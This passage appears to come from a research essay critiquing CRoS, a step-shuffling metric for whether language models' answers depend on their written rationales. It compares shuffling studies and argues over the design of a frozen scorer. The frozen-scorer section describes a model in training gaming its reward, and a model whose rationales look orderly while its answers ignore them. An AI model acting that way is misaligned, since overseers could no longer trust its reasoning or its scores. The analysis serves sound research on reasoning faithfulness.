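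In the rationale about rolls, "People ate 6 rolls" can go anywhere before the last line, which gives three valid orders. The two that differ from the original have τ values of 0.67 and 0.33, so CRoS would reject both and score only orders that break the logic. The threshold fails when more of the steps are independent. For example, a rationale might rule out options A, B, C and D of a multiple-choice question in four separate lines, leaving E. All 24 orders of those lines are sound, including the exact reverse. The answer may depend entirely on those lines, but F would be close to zero, and the rationale would probably rank last among the correct samples.

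Such rationales are probably common. He and colleagues used a language model to write solutions to about 1,000 problems from each of three sets of logic questions, and obtained a reordered version for roughly 60%. They then trained models on both versions, which teaches almost the opposite lesson from CRoS. Accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 points on average.

Language models may also make little use of the order of the lines when they read a finished rationale. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of rationales from three large models and had each model answer immediately. Accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, changed by at most one point. Shuffling had just as little effect on a version of one model that had only been pretrained. Their summary puts the loss at less than half a point in all three subjects they tested, but their results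 for programming problems show drops of 2 to 10 points.

One reason for this tolerance is that the rationale usually states the answer, and shuffling doesn't remove it. In one of the three models, masking the answer lowered accuracy on AIME from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only slightly further, to 71.3%, so the model could still work out most answers from lines in the wrong order.

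CRoS could still detect a real effect. It measures probabilities, which can fall well before an answer changes, and a 4-billion-parameter model may be less tolerant of scrambled steps than models with 32 billion or more. Its scores were small, though. In one test, Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted an answer-revealing sentence at different points in a rationale. Depending on the sentence's position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. They conclude that CRoS is the least sensitive to such content. But the three scores are on different scales, and the CRoS score varied slightly more relative to its size than the adding-mistakes score did.

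Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, raise a related doubt about scores based on a model's probabilities. They used such scores to pick the best of ten rationales, then repeated the selection after shuffling the steps. The average accuracy of the selected answers fell by just under 2 points for two models and rose by about 2 for a third, so the scores apparently reflected the fluency of the sentences more than their logical order. They proposed a contrastive score meant to isolate what the links between steps contribute, and it selected better answers. This is some evidence for CRoS, which also compares an intact rationale with a disrupted one, although CRoS scores the answer's probability and Kim and Kim scored the rationale's.

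A scrambled rationale is also something the model would never write, so part of any fall in probability under CRoS may occur because the text is strange. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that edits of this sort had small and unstable effects on models' decisions, compared with letting the model write a new continuation and choosing one with the desired property.

### A frozen scorer

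A frozen copy calculates F, rather than the model in training. There is a good case for this choice, because a frozen scorer scores the same rationale the same way throughout training, and the model can't raise its reward by changing the scorer. If the model in training scored itself, it could raise F by getting worse at handling any unusual order of steps, without writing better rationales. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on long tasks, also uses a frozen copy of the starting model to estimate how close a partial record is to the right answer.

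But the frozen copy shows only how the starting model would read the rationale. Suppose the model learns during training to solve Survo grids as soon as it reads them. It could still write an orderly derivation that the frozen copy, which has 2% accuracy on these puzzles, needs to find the answer. F would be high, even though the trained model's own answer would not depend on the rationale. CRoS would then resemble a simulator test, with the old model as the simulator.

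Yu, Chen and colleagues evaluate accuracy, reasoning, hints and refusals, but not whether the trained model's answers change when its rationales are edited. They assume that the changes in all four come from answers depending more on rationales. Running the early-answering and adding-mistakes tests on the trained model would be a first step in checking this, and recalculating F with the trained model instead of the frozen one would show how much the two models now differ.
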